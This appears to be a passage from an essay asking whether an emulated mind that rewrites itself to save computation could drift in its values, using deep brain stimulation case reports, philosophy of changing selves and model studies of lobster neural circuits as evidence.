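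A single figure for sensitivity is misleading when there is a threshold, because the response is close to zero over most of the range and then very large over one small step. If an emulated mind tried half of a planned rewrite and noticed nothing, it could not conclude that the whole rewrite was safe. But the specialists were watching for conspicuous behaviour, so they may have missed smaller changes at lower voltages.

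The speed of the edit may matter too. *Elevated Mood States in Patients With Parkinson's Disease* (Seritan, Spiegel and colleagues, 2021) describes a man who became giddy and restless within hours when stimulation on one contact began at 1 volt. When his doctors raised the voltage slowly, he tolerated up to 2.9 volts on that contact without the giddiness. The coin collector's doctors also went on to treat him at 3.3 volts through the contact that had triggered his euphoria, which suggests that the euphoria did not last. The brain apparently adapts. If an emulation adapted in the same way, a series of small rewrites might not cause the odd behaviour that would reveal a sudden one.

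### Two millimetres

*Anatomy and Connectivity of the Subthalamic Nucleus in Humans and Non-human Primates* (Emmi, Antonini and colleagues, 2020) lists five studies that put the volume of one subthalamic nucleus (STN) at between 114 and 240 cubic millimetres and its neuron count at between about 240,000 and 561,000. *Sex Differences in the Adult Human Brain* (Ritchie, Cox and colleagues, 2018) reports an average brain volume of 1,116 cubic centimetres in women and 1,234 in men, from a sample of 5,216 British adults. The two STNs together take up between 0.02 and 0.04 percent of the brain's volume, and each contains fewer than one in 150,000 of the brain's neurons. The two nuclei accumbens, at roughly half a cubic centimetre each, take up about 0.08 percent of the volume.

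These figures show that a small edit can have a large effect. Showing that location matters more than size requires comparing edits of similar size in different places. The electrode contacts in these studies are 2 millimetres apart, centre to centre. The filmed man's first impulsive episode began when clinicians moved the stimulation on the left down by one contact, at almost the same voltage, and ended when they moved it back up. They had also adjusted the right side, so the comparison does not fully isolate the change on the left. At 11 of the 24 sites where Chen and colleagues found hypomania, doctors eventually treated the patient through a contact one or two positions higher.

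Clinicians usually explain this by dividing the STN into three parts, for movement, thinking and emotion, with the emotional part at the lower inner end. Coutinho and colleagues' computer model fits that explanation on the left, where the extra contact sent more current into the lower inner part. But a similar amount of current reached the same part on the right and barely affected the man's mood. The left side isn't generally the sensitive one either, since 11 of the 24 sites in Taiwan were on the right. Chen and colleagues could reconstruct the exact position of 12 contacts that caused hypomania. Only three lay on the border of the emotional part, and four did not touch the STN. The current may have reached nerve fibres that run past the STN to the reward circuits.

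The three-part division is doubtful. Bokulić, Medenica and colleagues (2021) stained STN tissue from four brains and found different types of neuron mixed together, with no sign of three compartments (*The Stereological Analysis and Spatial Distribution of Neurons*). Recordings of activity may be a better guide than anatomy. During surgery, Chen and colleagues had recorded rhythms of 4 to 7 cycles a second around the electrode. The depth at which these rhythms were strongest had a correlation of 0.68 with the depth of the contact that later caused hypomania.

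### The interventions compared

| Intervention | Tissue affected | Kind of change | How often | Does it reverse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STN stimulation, testing every contact | A few millimetres around one contact | Euphoria, laughter, showing off | 22 of 70 patients (Chen and colleagues) | Yes, soon after switch-off |
| STN stimulation as routine treatment | The same | Elevated mood, impulsive acts | 4 to 15 percent of patients (Coutinho and colleagues) | Usually, with new settings, but some episodes last months |
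| STN stimulation during hard choices | The same | Shorter pause before acting | An average effect in small groups | Yes, with the current off |
| Accumbens stimulation for obsessive-compulsive disorder | Part of a structure of about half a cubic centimetre on each side | New taste in music | One case | Yes, whenever the current stopped |
| Dopamine agonists | Dopamine receptors throughout the brain | Compulsive gambling, buying, eating or sex | About 15 to 17 percent of Parkinson's patients taking them, at any one time | Usually, after withdrawal |
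| One dose of levodopa | Dopamine signalling throughout the brain | Less extra reluctance to hurt a stranger | A small average effect in a study of 86 people | Not tested |
| vmPFC lesion | Lower middle part of the frontal lobes | Erratic choices, more approval of harming one person to save several | Clearly erratic choices in 4 of 13 patients | The damage is permanent |
| Orbitofrontal tumour | Underside of the right frontal lobe | Sexual urges towards children | One case | Yes, twice, after surgery |

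The rate of hypomania depends heavily on how thoroughly researchers looked for it. Nearly a third of the patients in Taiwan became hypomanic when specialists tried every electrode contact. In a review of 1,389 patients that Emmi and colleagues cite, 4 percent showed signs of hypomania after treatment, when doctors were trying to avoid the contacts that cause it.

Reversal is also less complete than the table suggests. The systematic review *Psychiatric disorders after deep brain stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus* mentions drug treatment as an option for mania that continues after doctors stop the stimulation. A stroke can damage the STN permanently. *Hemiballismus, Hyperphagia, and Behavioral Changes following Subthalamic Infarct* (Etemadifar, Abtahi and colleagues, 2012) describes a 60-year-old man who, after such a stroke, began to overeat, became aggressive and irritable, and sometimes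 used obscene language.

### What moved, and what seems to have stayed

An edit could alter how strongly a reward attracts a person, how much they learn from losses, how long they pause before acting, or which commitments they would defend on reflection. The filmed man said he had been "doing things he wanted to do but also did not want to do" at home. His urges had grown stronger or his restraint had weakened, but he evidently still thought he should not grab people.

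Some laboratory results suggest that stimulation changes how strongly rewards attract patients. According to *Proceedings of the 11th Annual Deep Brain Stimulation Think Tank*, Valerie Voon's group found that stimulating the lower STN contacts made patients' emotional responses more positive and, at high frequency, made them seek more risk. This qualifies the earlier finding that STN stimulation mostly makes people hasty without making them fonder of risk, because the effect may depend on which contact carries the current. Rewards can also become less attractive. *Mood Effects After Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease* warns that patients whose doctors withdraw all their dopamine drugs after surgery may slowly become apathetic and lose the capacity for pleasure.

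The pause before acting is at least as easy to change, since stimulation lasting a tenth of a second shortened it. Dopamine drugs can weaken learning from losses within a single session, though this affects a person's behaviour only after several losses. Healthy people usually learn faster when they are earning rewards for themselves than for others, but brain damage can change this. *Ventromedial prefrontal cortex lesions disrupt learning to reward others* reports that this advantage was smaller in patients with vmPFC lesions, and that damage to two neighbouring areas specifically impaired learning to earn rewards for someone else. A man with that impairment might care about his wife as much as ever but be slow to learn what pleases her.

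The best evidence on reflective commitments comes from politics. Mass General Brigham's *Brain Circuit Associated with Intensity of Involvement Across the Political Spectrum Identified* describes a study of 124 American veterans with penetrating head wounds. The veterans rated how interested they were in politics and how often they followed and discussed it. Those with damage in places connected to certain areas involved in self-control were more engaged, and those with damage in places connected to the amygdala and part of the temporal lobes were less engaged. The location of the damage had no detectable relationship with whether a veteran was liberal or conservative.

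The damage seems to have altered how much people cared about politics without changing their opinions, but the study cannot establish that. Northwestern University's *study identifies brain areas that influence political intensity* (2025) explains that the veterans answered 40 to 45 years after being wounded and had to recall their earlier politics. The team also used lesion network mapping, the method whose foundations are in dispute. Wounds in the same place might also have made some men more conservative and others more liberal, in which case the location would not predict the men's views even though the wounds had changed those views.

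So a current that reaches a tiny fraction of the brain can easily change the pause and the pull of rewards, in some patients within a minute. Learning from losses is also fairly easy to change. There is much less evidence that a small edit can change what someone would defend on reflection. Janet, who cared less about other people after accumbens stimulation and thought this was her true self, may be an exception. Another possible exception comes from a study of 15 patients by Bentrup and colleagues, in which moral reasoning, scored on a six-level scale, declined after DBS. But researchers have seldom looked for such changes. Even the Cleveland study covered only three characteristics per patient, and nobody seems to have recorded a patient's considered commitments in detail before an operation and gone through them again years later.

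### Why patients might mislead in either direction

Doctors publish case reports about patients who surprise them. The filmed man appears both in the 2024 paper and as the first case in Seritan and colleagues' series, so someone counting reports could easily count him twice. That series came from 82 patients whom the centre's psychiatrist had seen, a group likely to have more psychiatric problems than usual. Nine of them had episodes of elevated mood, and the paper describes the five most instructive cases.

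The patients were also ill. The filmed man had mild cognitive impairment, and before surgery he had become hypersexual and hallucinated after an increase in his Parkinson's medication. Four of the five men in the series reacted at unusually low settings, and all four had psychiatric risk factors such as an earlier impulse control disorder or relatives with bipolar disorder. A healthy brain might be less sensitive, but this is far from certain, because Chen and colleagues found no link between hypomania and patients' age, sex or symptoms before surgery.

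Stimulation is a crude edit as well. Bokulić and colleagues measured about 3,300 neurons per cubic millimetre in one set of slices. At that density, a field 2 millimetres in radius would contain about 110,000 neurons. The pulses arrive regardless of what those neurons are doing, and they also affect fibres passing through the field. Someone editing an emulation could alter a single connection without changing its neighbours.

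All of this suggests that an emulation's values would be less fragile than patients' cases imply, but there are also reasons to think they would be more fragile. Surgical teams usually turn away people with dementia, psychosis or severe untreated depression, so trials leave out many of those most likely to react badly. Ineichen, Baumann-Vogel and Christen (2016), in *Deep Brain Stimulation: In Search of Reliable Instruments*, argue that standard tests can miss subtle changes in convictions and values and that doctors probably underreport them. They cite interviews by Lewis and colleagues in which 22 percent of patients and 44 percent of caregivers thought the patient's personality had changed after DBS. The standard scales in the same study did not adequately capture these changes. In another study they cite, personality traits had improved in 35 percent of patients and worsened in 35 percent,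 which an average could easily have hidden.

The number of edits may matter most. A patient usually has one or two electrodes, and clinicians try a limited number of settings, but an emulated mind optimizing itself could make thousands of separate rewrites. If it made 5,000, and each had an independent one in a thousand chance of noticeably shifting its values, the probability that none did would be 0.999^5000, or about 0.7 percent.

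Shifts too small to notice could also accumulate. Suppose that each of 10,000 rewrites moved some value by a hundredth of the smallest noticeable amount. If the shifts were in random directions, they would mostly cancel out, and the total would typically be about the smallest noticeable amount, because random steps add up as the square root of their number. If they were all in the same direction, the total would be a hundred times larger. Rewrites that all aim to save computation might well shift a value in the same direction, for example by each slightly shortening the mind's pause before acting.

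## Would a changed mind notice the change or want it undone?

If an emulated mind's rewrites all nudged its values in the same direction, it could still correct the drift if it noticed and disliked it. But it would have to notice the drift with circuits it had just rewritten, and judge it by the values it had by then. People with brain stimulators have the same problem when they judge themselves. Some do not realise that they have changed, and others do but want to stay that way.

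### What relatives notice and patients miss

*Hypomania as an adverse effect of subthalamic nucleus stimulation* (2006) describes two people with Parkinson's disease who became hypomanic after surgeons implanted electrodes in the subthalamic nucleus. Neither had had a mood disorder before. Both moved far better after the operation and complained of no side effects. Their families reported the hypomania, which was doing harm. New stimulation settings ended it, and the patients kept their improvement in movement.

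Two cases cannot show how often this happens. In *Subjectively perceived personality and mood changes associated with subthalamic stimulation* (2015), Lewis, Maier and colleagues assessed 27 Parkinson's patients before STN surgery and a year after it. Six patients thought their personality had changed, while 10 of the 23 caregivers thought the patient's had. With so few people, chance could account for much of the gap. But even if the caregivers of all six patients agreed with them, another four caregivers saw a change that the patient did not. The patients did notice some changes, since 12 of 21 said their mood had improved.

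Patients and relatives may disagree most about how the patient treats other people. In the Swedish and Danish study by Scharfenort and colleagues, 17 patients with DBS and one close relative of each looked back on the same five traits. They largely agreed about extraversion, which 12 patients and 13 relatives thought had fallen. But eight patients felt that they had become more agreeable, meaning more helpful and sympathetic, while seven relatives thought the patient had become less so. (The paper's abstract gives four relatives instead of seven.) The p-value for this disagreement was 0.008, which narrowly misses the 0.005 required by a strict correction for testing five traits in two treatment groups. The pattern is still worrying, because patients who wrongly believe they have become kinder will give reassuring answers to a questionnaire about kindness, even if they have become colder.

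Some patients notice that they have changed only when someone asks. Adrian, the man who took up Johnny Cash, told de Haan and colleagues that a few minutes after his stimulator began to work, somebody asked whether he noticed that he had changed completely. He had not, but he agreed as soon as he thought about it. Other patients might not agree even when asked. In Oslo, relatives reported that patients had become hastier, but this hardly showed in the patients' own ratings, and Pham and colleagues warn that patients may be unaware of such changes.

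De Haan and colleagues suggest that if stimulation makes people reflect less, it will also make them worse at assessing themselves. Several of their patients said they had become more careless in general, and their lack of concern about having changed may have been part of that carelessness. De Haan and colleagues compare this to being drunk, which few people find worrying at the time.

Relatives are not a perfect check either. A wife may never have known her husband without his illness, and her opinion of him now may depend on what he has done to the marriage. Twelve of the 18 patients in the study had wondered how to tell a side effect from their real selves. Most of them compared themselves with how they had been before the illness. One man's older sister told him that she saw the cheerful, mischievous boy she remembered. Another patient judged her new behaviour by whether she felt good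 about it, which is risky because the current may also have affected that feeling.

### Patients who asked for more

*Can You Overdose on Happiness?*, a Nautilus extract from a book by the science writer Lone Frank, describes a 33-year-old German man with obsessive-compulsive disorder and severe anxiety. Electrodes in his nucleus accumbens had helped. When he came to a hospital in Tübingen for a new battery, the neurologist Matthis Synofzik tried settings from 1 to 5 volts and asked him to rate his happiness and anxiety out of 10 at each one.

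At 1 volt his happiness was about 2 and his anxiety 8. At 2 volts they were 3 and 6. At 4 volts he smiled broadly, rated his happiness at 10, and had no anxiety. At 5 volts he found the feeling "fantastic but a bit too much", and his anxiety rose to 7. The two men agreed on 3 volts, which left him roughly normal on both scales. The next day, before going home, he asked Synofzik to turn the voltage up because he wanted to be a little happier in the coming weeks.

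Synofzik refused. He told the patient that permanent rapture might not be healthy and that people need room for their moods to rise and fall. He and two colleagues later wrote that doctors have no duty to go beyond established therapeutic settings just because a patient wants them to. The man gave in but eventually stopped coming to his check-ups.

He made the request at 3 volts, when his mood was ordinary rather than euphoric. He had also shown some judgement at the higher settings, since he found 5 volts excessive while he was experiencing it. But he could remember feeling perfectly happy the day before, and a single trial of an altered state may be enough to make someone want it back, even after it has ended.

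Wanting more stimulation can also crowd out everything else. Frank describes a 1986 case of a woman who had an electrode in her thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, to treat chronic pain. She could control the current herself and discovered that it gave her erotic pleasure. Over two years she lost interest in her husband and children, neglected her hygiene, and spent whole days pressing the button, until she had an open sore on the finger she used. She sought help only when her family pressured her. Her behaviour shows how strongly she wanted the stimulation, but people can want something this much and still wish they didn't.

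Damiaan Denys, one of the psychiatrists who treated Mr. B., told a Dutch newspaper about a young woman with obsessive-compulsive disorder who suddenly felt very happy at one setting of her device, although her compulsions were no better. She begged him to keep that setting. Denys replied that his job was to relieve her complaints, not to make her happy, and he switched the device off.

All of these patients except the woman with the button needed a doctor's agreement to change their stimulation. An emulated mind that could edit itself would, like her, be able to act without a doctor, and it could change far more of itself than she could with one electrode.

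### Was the request her own?

One reason to discount the young woman's request is that the current may have distorted her judgement. She felt her life was going well, but she still spent her days on compulsions, and a brighter mood could have made them seem less important than they were. With the current off, she might have wanted the doctors to keep looking for a setting that treated her illness.

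But a cheerful person can understand a choice as well as a gloomy person can, and her earlier misery was as much a product of her brain as her happiness was. She may also have been right about her life. In *Effects of Deep Brain Stimulation on the Lived Experience*, De Haan, Rietveld and colleagues (2015) reported that some patients found life much more liveable even though their scores on the standard symptom scale had hardly changed, and a doctor using the scale alone would have judged the treatment a failure. For some, the improvement made the difference between being suicidal or not.

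The ethicist Maartje Schermer, whose view de Haan and colleagues discuss, holds that a change belongs to a person if she identifies with it. The idea comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. People have many desires, and the ones that are truly theirs are those they endorse on reflection. A smoker who craves a cigarette and hates the craving does not identify with it, for example. By this test the young woman's new outlook was her own if she knew that the current had caused it and still approved. (Denys could have refused her anyway, because a patient's right to turn down a treatment does not include a right to demand one.)

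De Haan and colleagues object that this test fails when the patient's self-assessment is unreliable. The smoker can view his craving critically because nicotine has not changed his opinion of smoking. A current that changed both the desire and the opinion would make them agree, and the patient would then identify wholeheartedly with the change. The test works best for changes that affect only part of a person, such as the surge of sexual desire that one woman in their study felt was not hers.

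Meier and D'Sa (2025), in *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making*, propose asking the patient twice, once with the stimulator on and once with it off. They imagine a woman who has a stimulator for Parkinson's disease and has just learned that she has bowel cancer. With the device on, her mood is low, and she prefers a simple operation that will leave the cancer in place. With it off, she feels able to face a harder operation that might remove it. She understands her options equally well in both states, so no test of mental competence can settle which answer to follow.

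Meier and D'Sa consider five ways to settle it. Doctors could go by the state Ruth is in most of the time, since she will probably live with the result in that state, but her settings may change later. They could take her latest answer, as the law normally does, or her earliest, but either way the outcome may depend on whether the device happened to be on that day. They could offer different treatments until she makes the same choice in both states, but such a treatment may not exist.

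The remaining approach is to write down Ruth's reasons in one state, read them to her in the other, and ask whether they change her mind. Meier and D'Sa expect this to give the most detailed picture, but they see several problems. Patients often cannot tell the effects of the current from their own reasoning, because the two blend into a single convincing story. Ruth will also remember the first conversation, so she cannot return to exactly her earlier state. If she still gives different answers in the two states after hearing both sets of reasons in each, there is no neutral third state in which to ask her. Meier and D'Sa do not choose between the five methods, because they think the choice depends on unsettled questions about what makes a preference authentic.

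Because long-term stimulation can reorganise the brain, even matching answers suggest only that the current is not what decides the matter today.

### Six weeks without the current

*Persistence of Mania After Cessation of Stimulation Following Subthalamic Deep Brain Stimulation* describes a patient in Brisbane whose mania did not stop when doctors switched the device off. He was a 64-year-old factory supervisor with Parkinson's disease and a history of mild to moderate depression. His depression and anxiety lifted as soon as stimulation began. In an interview six months later, he said he looked forward to each day and enjoyed company. He admitted that he had become more aggressive in what he said to people, but added, "I think it was always in me".

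His doctors noticed that his mood was slightly raised at every visit, but he and his wife strongly resisted any adjustment. He feared sinking back into depression, and she was glad that he now spent his days seeing friends or fishing instead of sitting in front of the television. Asking a close relative would not have exposed a problem here, because she liked the change too.

Nine months after the operation, doctors switched on an additional contact on the right side to treat remaining movement symptoms. Within about a week of his going home, his family reported that he was preoccupied with gambling and constantly irritable. He refused to come back for an adjustment. Police later stopped him for dangerous driving, and a psychiatrist found him severely manic. He believed his doctors were conspiring with senior police officers to ruin his reputation. He came to think his wife was involved and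 threatened to kill her.

When doctors turned the stimulator off, his Parkinson's symptoms returned immediately, but the mania and delusions continued. He spent six weeks in a psychiatric ward, where doctors treated him with lithium and an antipsychotic drug. He and his family then asked for the stimulation back. The doctors slowly raised it to the earlier level, and his good mood returned without the mania. He never accepted that stimulation had contributed to the episode or that he had been mentally ill.

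The case report suggests that months of stimulation had altered the circuits for mood and restraint, so that they no longer depended on the current. The extra contact may instead have set off a manic episode that ran its course, since mania from other causes can also last for weeks. Either way, the effect continued for some time after the cause was removed.

An emulation could undo a change more completely than switching off a current does, because loading a saved copy would also remove whatever its circuits had learned since. But it would have to be willing to load the copy. This man refused to return to the clinic when he most needed to, and even after he recovered he did not think anything had gone wrong.

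### The man who chose the ward

A patient in the Netherlands regained his judgement when doctors reduced his STN stimulation, and he used it to make a surprising choice. *Manipulation of mental competence* (2004), a case report by the psychiatrist Albert Leentjens and others in *Nederlands Tijdschrift voor Geneeskunde*, describes a 62-year-old man who had received the stimulation for three years. He had become manic, with chaotic behaviour, delusions of grandeur and serious debts, and a mood stabiliser did not help.

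Adjusting the stimulation restored his normal mood, insight and ability to make decisions, but left him bedridden. The doctors could find no setting between these extremes. Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017) later explained that the margin had narrowed as his disease progressed. He could live in a nursing home, clear-minded but barely able to move, or in a psychiatric ward, manic but able to move about and look after himself.

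After a thorough ethical review, the doctors asked him to choose while the stimulation was off, because they judged him competent only in that state. He chose to be legally committed to a psychiatric hospital with the stimulation turned back on, and the doctors did as he wished.

He had not come to approve of mania. As far as anyone can tell, he knew what it did to him and accepted it so that he could move. He also chose to live under supervision while manic, which would limit the harm he could do. A person can therefore agree to become someone whose values he rejects. If an emulated mind agreed to a rewrite because it badly needed the savings, its agreement would not show that it expected its values to survive.

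### Which self should decide?

Philosophers have argued over who has authority when a person's values change. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined a young nineteenth-century Russian nobleman who will inherit vast estates. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise never to revoke it, even if he begs her, and tells her to think of the man who begs as somebody else. In middle age he asks her to revoke it. Parfit thought she might reasonably feel bound by her promise to the young man, and that the older one could not release her from it.

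The Dutch patient's doctors were in much the same position as the nobleman's wife. Suppose that, once stimulated, the patient had demanded to leave the ward. If the earlier self has authority, the doctors should have kept him there, as he asked when his mind was clear. This seems right, but his case is relatively easy because his later self was not competent to decide. It is harder to say that the wife should ignore a sane man of fifty. If the earlier self always had authority, nobody could legitimately outgrow the opinions they held at twenty.

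It is also unclear which earlier self's judgment should count. The Dutch patient had presumably never considered life in a psychiatric ward before his surgery, and by the time he chose it he had lived through three years of stimulation and an episode of mania. An emulated mind that had rewritten itself 5,000 times would have 5,000 earlier selves. Each might accept the next version as a fair successor, yet the original might be appalled by the last.

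Giving authority to the later self avoids holding people to opinions they have outgrown, and the later self knows what the new life is like. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argued that some experiences, such as having a first child, teach people something they could not have learned in any other way and also change what they care about. Someone deciding whether to have a child therefore cannot work out in advance how much they will value the result. Paul suggested that they could instead decide whether they want to discover who they will become.

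That advice would not have helped the Dutch patient much, because he had already been both manic and bedridden and could presumably remember something of each, though his memories of mania may have felt different when he was calm. His difficulty was deciding whose standards to judge the two lives by. If the manic man had the final say, he could have walked out of the ward and run up more debts. Most people who favour the later self would add that it must be competent, in which case the decision goes back to the unstimulated man.

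A third approach gives every self a say. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew argued that a person should add up how much their past, present and future selves value an outcome, with a weight for each self. Suppose the patient is going to be stimulated, and the remaining question is whether he should live on the ward or at liberty. The calm man rates the ward at 5 out of 10 and liberty at 1, because he dreads the debts. The manic man rates the ward at 4 and liberty at 10. If the calm man's opinion has weight w and the manic man's has weight 1 − w, the totals are

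ward: 5w + 4(1 − w) = 4 + w

liberty: 1w + 10(1 − w) = 10 − 9w

The ward wins if w is greater than 0.6. The numbers are invented, but the example shows how much the result depends on the weights, which Pettigrew gives people considerable freedom to set. Adding the scores also assumes that a 10 from a manic man means as much as a 10 from a calm one, although mania tends to make everything seem wonderful. A self-editing mind could exploit this by making itself delighted with whatever happened, so that its scores would outweigh those of its more discerning earlier selves.

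One could instead require both selves to agree. Their agreement would be reassuring if the nobleman still wanted to give his land away at fifty, or if Ruth chose the same operation with her stimulator on and off. But the rule gives no clear answer for the Dutch patient. He consented while unstimulated, and nobody would have counted his consent or refusal while he was manic. While waiting for agreement, his doctors would still have had to leave the stimulator on or off, and so choose one of the two lives for him.

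Whichever rule one prefers, approval after the change is weak evidence that the change was good, because the person is judging it by their new values. For example, suppose that people later approve of 95 percent of good changes and 90 percent of bad ones. Someone who thought beforehand that a change was 80 percent likely to be good should raise that estimate only to about 81 percent if the changed person approves, but lower it to about 67 percent if the person regrets it. Regret is more informative because it is rarer and because people judging by their new values are usually inclined to approve.

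Approval would be stronger evidence if patients often rejected bad changes, and sometimes they do. The man in Tübingen said that 5 volts was too much, and the woman with the unfamiliar sexual desire asked her therapist to change the settings. Their judgment seems to have survived well enough for them to object to the other changes in themselves, while the Brisbane patient's apparently did not.

The same objection applies to an earlier self that disapproves, since it is also judging by its own values. That matters when someone may have grown wiser, but in a rewrite meant only to save computation, the mind learned nothing that gave it a reason to care about different things. If it no longer cares about losing touch with its brother, its contentment does not justify the rewrite, which was supposed to leave that concern unchanged.

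## Can a rewrite save computation, keep behaviour and still alter values?

A rewrite could in principle save computation and keep behaviour while still altering values, though some kinds of rewrite are much more likely to do this than others. Some could save computation without changing anything the person cares about, while others could remove a value that seldom affects the person's ordinary conduct and leave that conduct exactly as it was.

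### From faster code to a new reward system

The safest way to save computation is to run the same model on better code. For example, instead of updating a silent neuron thousands of times a second, a program can wait until a signal arrives and then calculate in one step how far the neuron's voltage has drifted. The rule by which the mind's state changes stays the same. Small differences still arise because computers round numbers, so adding the same inputs in a different order can change the last digit of the sum. Since brains are probably chaotic, these differences might eventually change a choice, such as whether the mind orders soup or fish. That is no worse than the effect of noise in a biological brain, as long as the rounding errors go up as often as down. If the program always rounded down when it updated the strength of a connection, the connection would slowly weaken.

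Dropping biological detail is riskier, because nobody knows how much of it a mind needs. Engineers would have to leave something out and watch for a difference. A stress hormone might have little effect on an ordinary day but a large one during a bereavement, so engineers who tested the mind only on ordinary days would conclude that they could leave it out.

The engineers could also replace a whole group of neurons with a fitted function. They would record the signals going into and out of, say, 10,000 neurons for a month, find a simpler formula that gives nearly the same outputs, and delete the neurons. The formula will produce an output for any input, but it was fitted only to the recorded inputs, so its outputs for others may be wrong. Neurons also learn, and unless the engineers fit the way the group changes with experience, the formula will preserve the group as it was that month. If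 those neurons helped the person learn whom to trust, the person would go on trusting the same people no matter how those people behaved.

Pruning means deleting neurons and connections that seem to do nothing, and merging means replacing two that seem to do the same job with one. In both cases the engineers rely on not having seen an effect. A connection that matters only when someone asks the person to lie about a friend could look idle for months. A fitted function would at least imitate whatever the connection did during the recording, while pruning removes it altogether. (The ranking is rough, because a careless fit could easily do more harm than careful pruning.)

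Rewrites that redesign learning or reward are the riskiest, because they change what the mind will come to want. Suppose the gambler's one-pound bet now has a 55 percent chance of winning, so it is worth +0.10 pounds on average. A cautious mind that watches the bet and learns twice as fast from losses as from wins comes to expect −0.24 pounds, by the same calculation as before, and declines it. An engineer then saves some memory by using a single learning rate for wins and losses. The mind's stored expectations are intact, so at first it makes the same choices. But as it watches more rounds, its expectation climbs to +0.10 and it starts to gamble. This is arguably an improvement, since +0.10 is correct, but the mind uses the same learning rates for strangers, loans and mountain paths, and it never agreed to become bolder about all of them.

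### If the replacement were exact

There is a good argument that values would survive a perfect rewrite. Chalmers describes a gradual form of uploading in which a tiny device attaches to each neuron, learns to simulate it and then replaces it, until no biological neurons remain. If every device copies its neuron perfectly, the neighbouring neurons receive the same signals they would have received anyway. The person therefore behaves as usual throughout and need not notice anything. Chalmers used this scenario to argue that consciousness would survive uploading, and the argument works at least as well for values.

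Suppose an old circuit has state x, changes by the rule f and sends out signals g(x), and that a new circuit has state X, rule F and signals G(X). Let h be a translation that gives the matching new state for every old one. The replacement is exact if, for every state x and every input I,

h(f(I, x)) = F(I, h(x)) and G(h(x)) = g(x)

Matching states of the original and rewritten circuits must send out the same signals, and the same input must take them to states that match again. If the circuits start in matching states, they will still match after any number of steps. This includes learning, because the strengths of the connections are part of the state. The rest of the brain therefore receives the same signals whatever happens to the person later, so the person makes the same choices, gives the same reasons on reflection, and changes their mind in response to the same arguments.

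An exact replacement can still save computation. If two states of the old circuit send out the same signals now and would do so after any later inputs, the new circuit can use a single state for both. The new circuit would only simulate the old one, in Sandberg and Bostrom's sense, but the person would behave the same way in every possible situation.

Someone might object that caring is more than the role it plays in the mind, so a man could pass every test of loving his brother and feel nothing. Chalmers considers a similar objection about consciousness. If consciousness faded while behaviour stayed the same, people would be badly wrong about their own experience while still thinking and talking normally, which he finds implausible. The man would still smile when his brother arrived, miss him afterwards, and give up as much for him as before. Anyone who insisted that he had stopped caring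 would have to believe that caring makes no difference to what a person does, says or learns. That is conceivable, but then neither the man nor anyone else could discover the loss.

The bigger problem is that nobody is likely to make an exact replacement of anything complicated. Chalmers's argument requires each new part to "perfectly emulate" the old one, but his procedure lets the device take over once it simulates the neuron "well enough". Engineers cannot confirm an exact match by testing every case, because a circuit of just 300 parts, each either on or off, has 2^300 possible states, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Without a mathematical proof, they have to accept an approximate match and check it in a sample of situations.

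### One situation in ten thousand

Suppose the engineers require a rewritten mind to make the same choice as the original in 99.9 percent of situations, which allows ten different choices in every 10,000. Suppose also that the original person would never betray a friend, and that this refusal determines their choice in one situation in 10,000. The rewrite could remove the refusal entirely and use only a tenth of the allowance. If the rewritten mind faces 200 situations a day, it would betray a friend about seven times a year. A random sample of 1,000 situations would probably not include any in which the refusal mattered.

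If the rewrite's errors fell at random, the person would wrongly betray a friend in one of every thousand cases where the refusal mattered, or about once in 137 years. The greater danger is that errors collect in rare situations, and there is reason to expect this. Suppose two rewrites save the same amount of computation. One removes the refusal to betray a friend, which adds one error in 10,000 situations. The other makes the mind forget an acquaintance's name 1 percent of the time, and names come up in 5 percent of situations, so it adds five errors in 10,000. An automatic procedure that minimises the number of errors will choose the rewrite that removes the refusal.

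The engineers could tell the procedure to count a betrayal as heavily as 1,000 forgotten names. It would then keep the refusal, but only because somebody had thought of betrayal in advance. People cannot list everything they would refuse to do, and they often find out when someone asks them to do it.

More reassuringly, the refusal probably has no circuit to itself. It draws on affection for the friend, memories of what the friend has done, and the ability to imagine the friend's face on finding out. The mind uses all of these every day, so serious damage to them would show up in other ways. The patients who had lost the vmPFC on both sides still kept most of their moral rules, which suggests that such commitments do not depend on one part of the brain alone.

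But even slight damage to a value might be enough to change what a person does. Suppose loyalty to the friend has a weight of 10 in the person's decisions, and everyday temptations have weights between 1 and 3. A rewrite that lowers the weight of loyalty to 9 changes none of the everyday choices. Then someone offers a bribe with a weight of 9.5. The rewritten person takes it, though the original would have turned it down. No part of the mind is missing, and observing the person on ordinary days, even for a long time, would not have revealed the difference.

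### The same rhythm from different circuits

Biologists have found something similar in a much simpler system, a small cluster of neurons that controls stomach muscles in lobsters and crabs. Three types of neuron in the cluster fire in turn, over and over, in a pattern called the pyloric rhythm. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) asked how precisely the circuit has to be tuned to produce this rhythm. They built a model with three neurons and seven synapses, gave each synapse five or six possible strengths and each neuron five or six possible versions, and simulated all 20,250,000 combinations.

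About 20 percent of the model circuits fired in the right order. The researchers then compared 15 features of the rhythm, such as the length of each burst, with recordings from 99 lobsters, and 452,516 circuits (2.2 percent) fell within the natural range on all 15. These circuits differed greatly. In one pair with nearly identical rhythms, every setting shown differed at least threefold. Only one synapse had to be weak in almost every working circuit. Each of the others could take any strength tested, given suitable settings elsewhere in the circuit.

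Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, questioned whether a database of models can show that real circuits vary this much. Marder (2018), in *Differential resilience to perturbation of circuits with similar performance*, partly answered this doubt by citing experiments in which many important settings varied two- to sixfold between animals. The dispute about real lobsters matters less for an emulated mind. An emulation is itself a model circuit, so it is enough that two model circuits can behave alike with different settings.

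The differences appear under stress. Alonso and Marder (2020), in *Temperature compensation in a small rhythmic circuit*, found settings that kept 36 model circuits rhythmic from 10 to 25°C. Above that range, some circuits fell silent and others fired irregularly. They also removed one electric current at a time. Without a particular potassium current, one model kept a slower rhythm at 10°C but fell silent at 25°C. In another model, removing a different potassium current wrecked the rhythm at 10°C but did little harm at 25°C. An engineer who pruned the first model after testing it only at 10°C could therefore delete a current it needs at 25°C.

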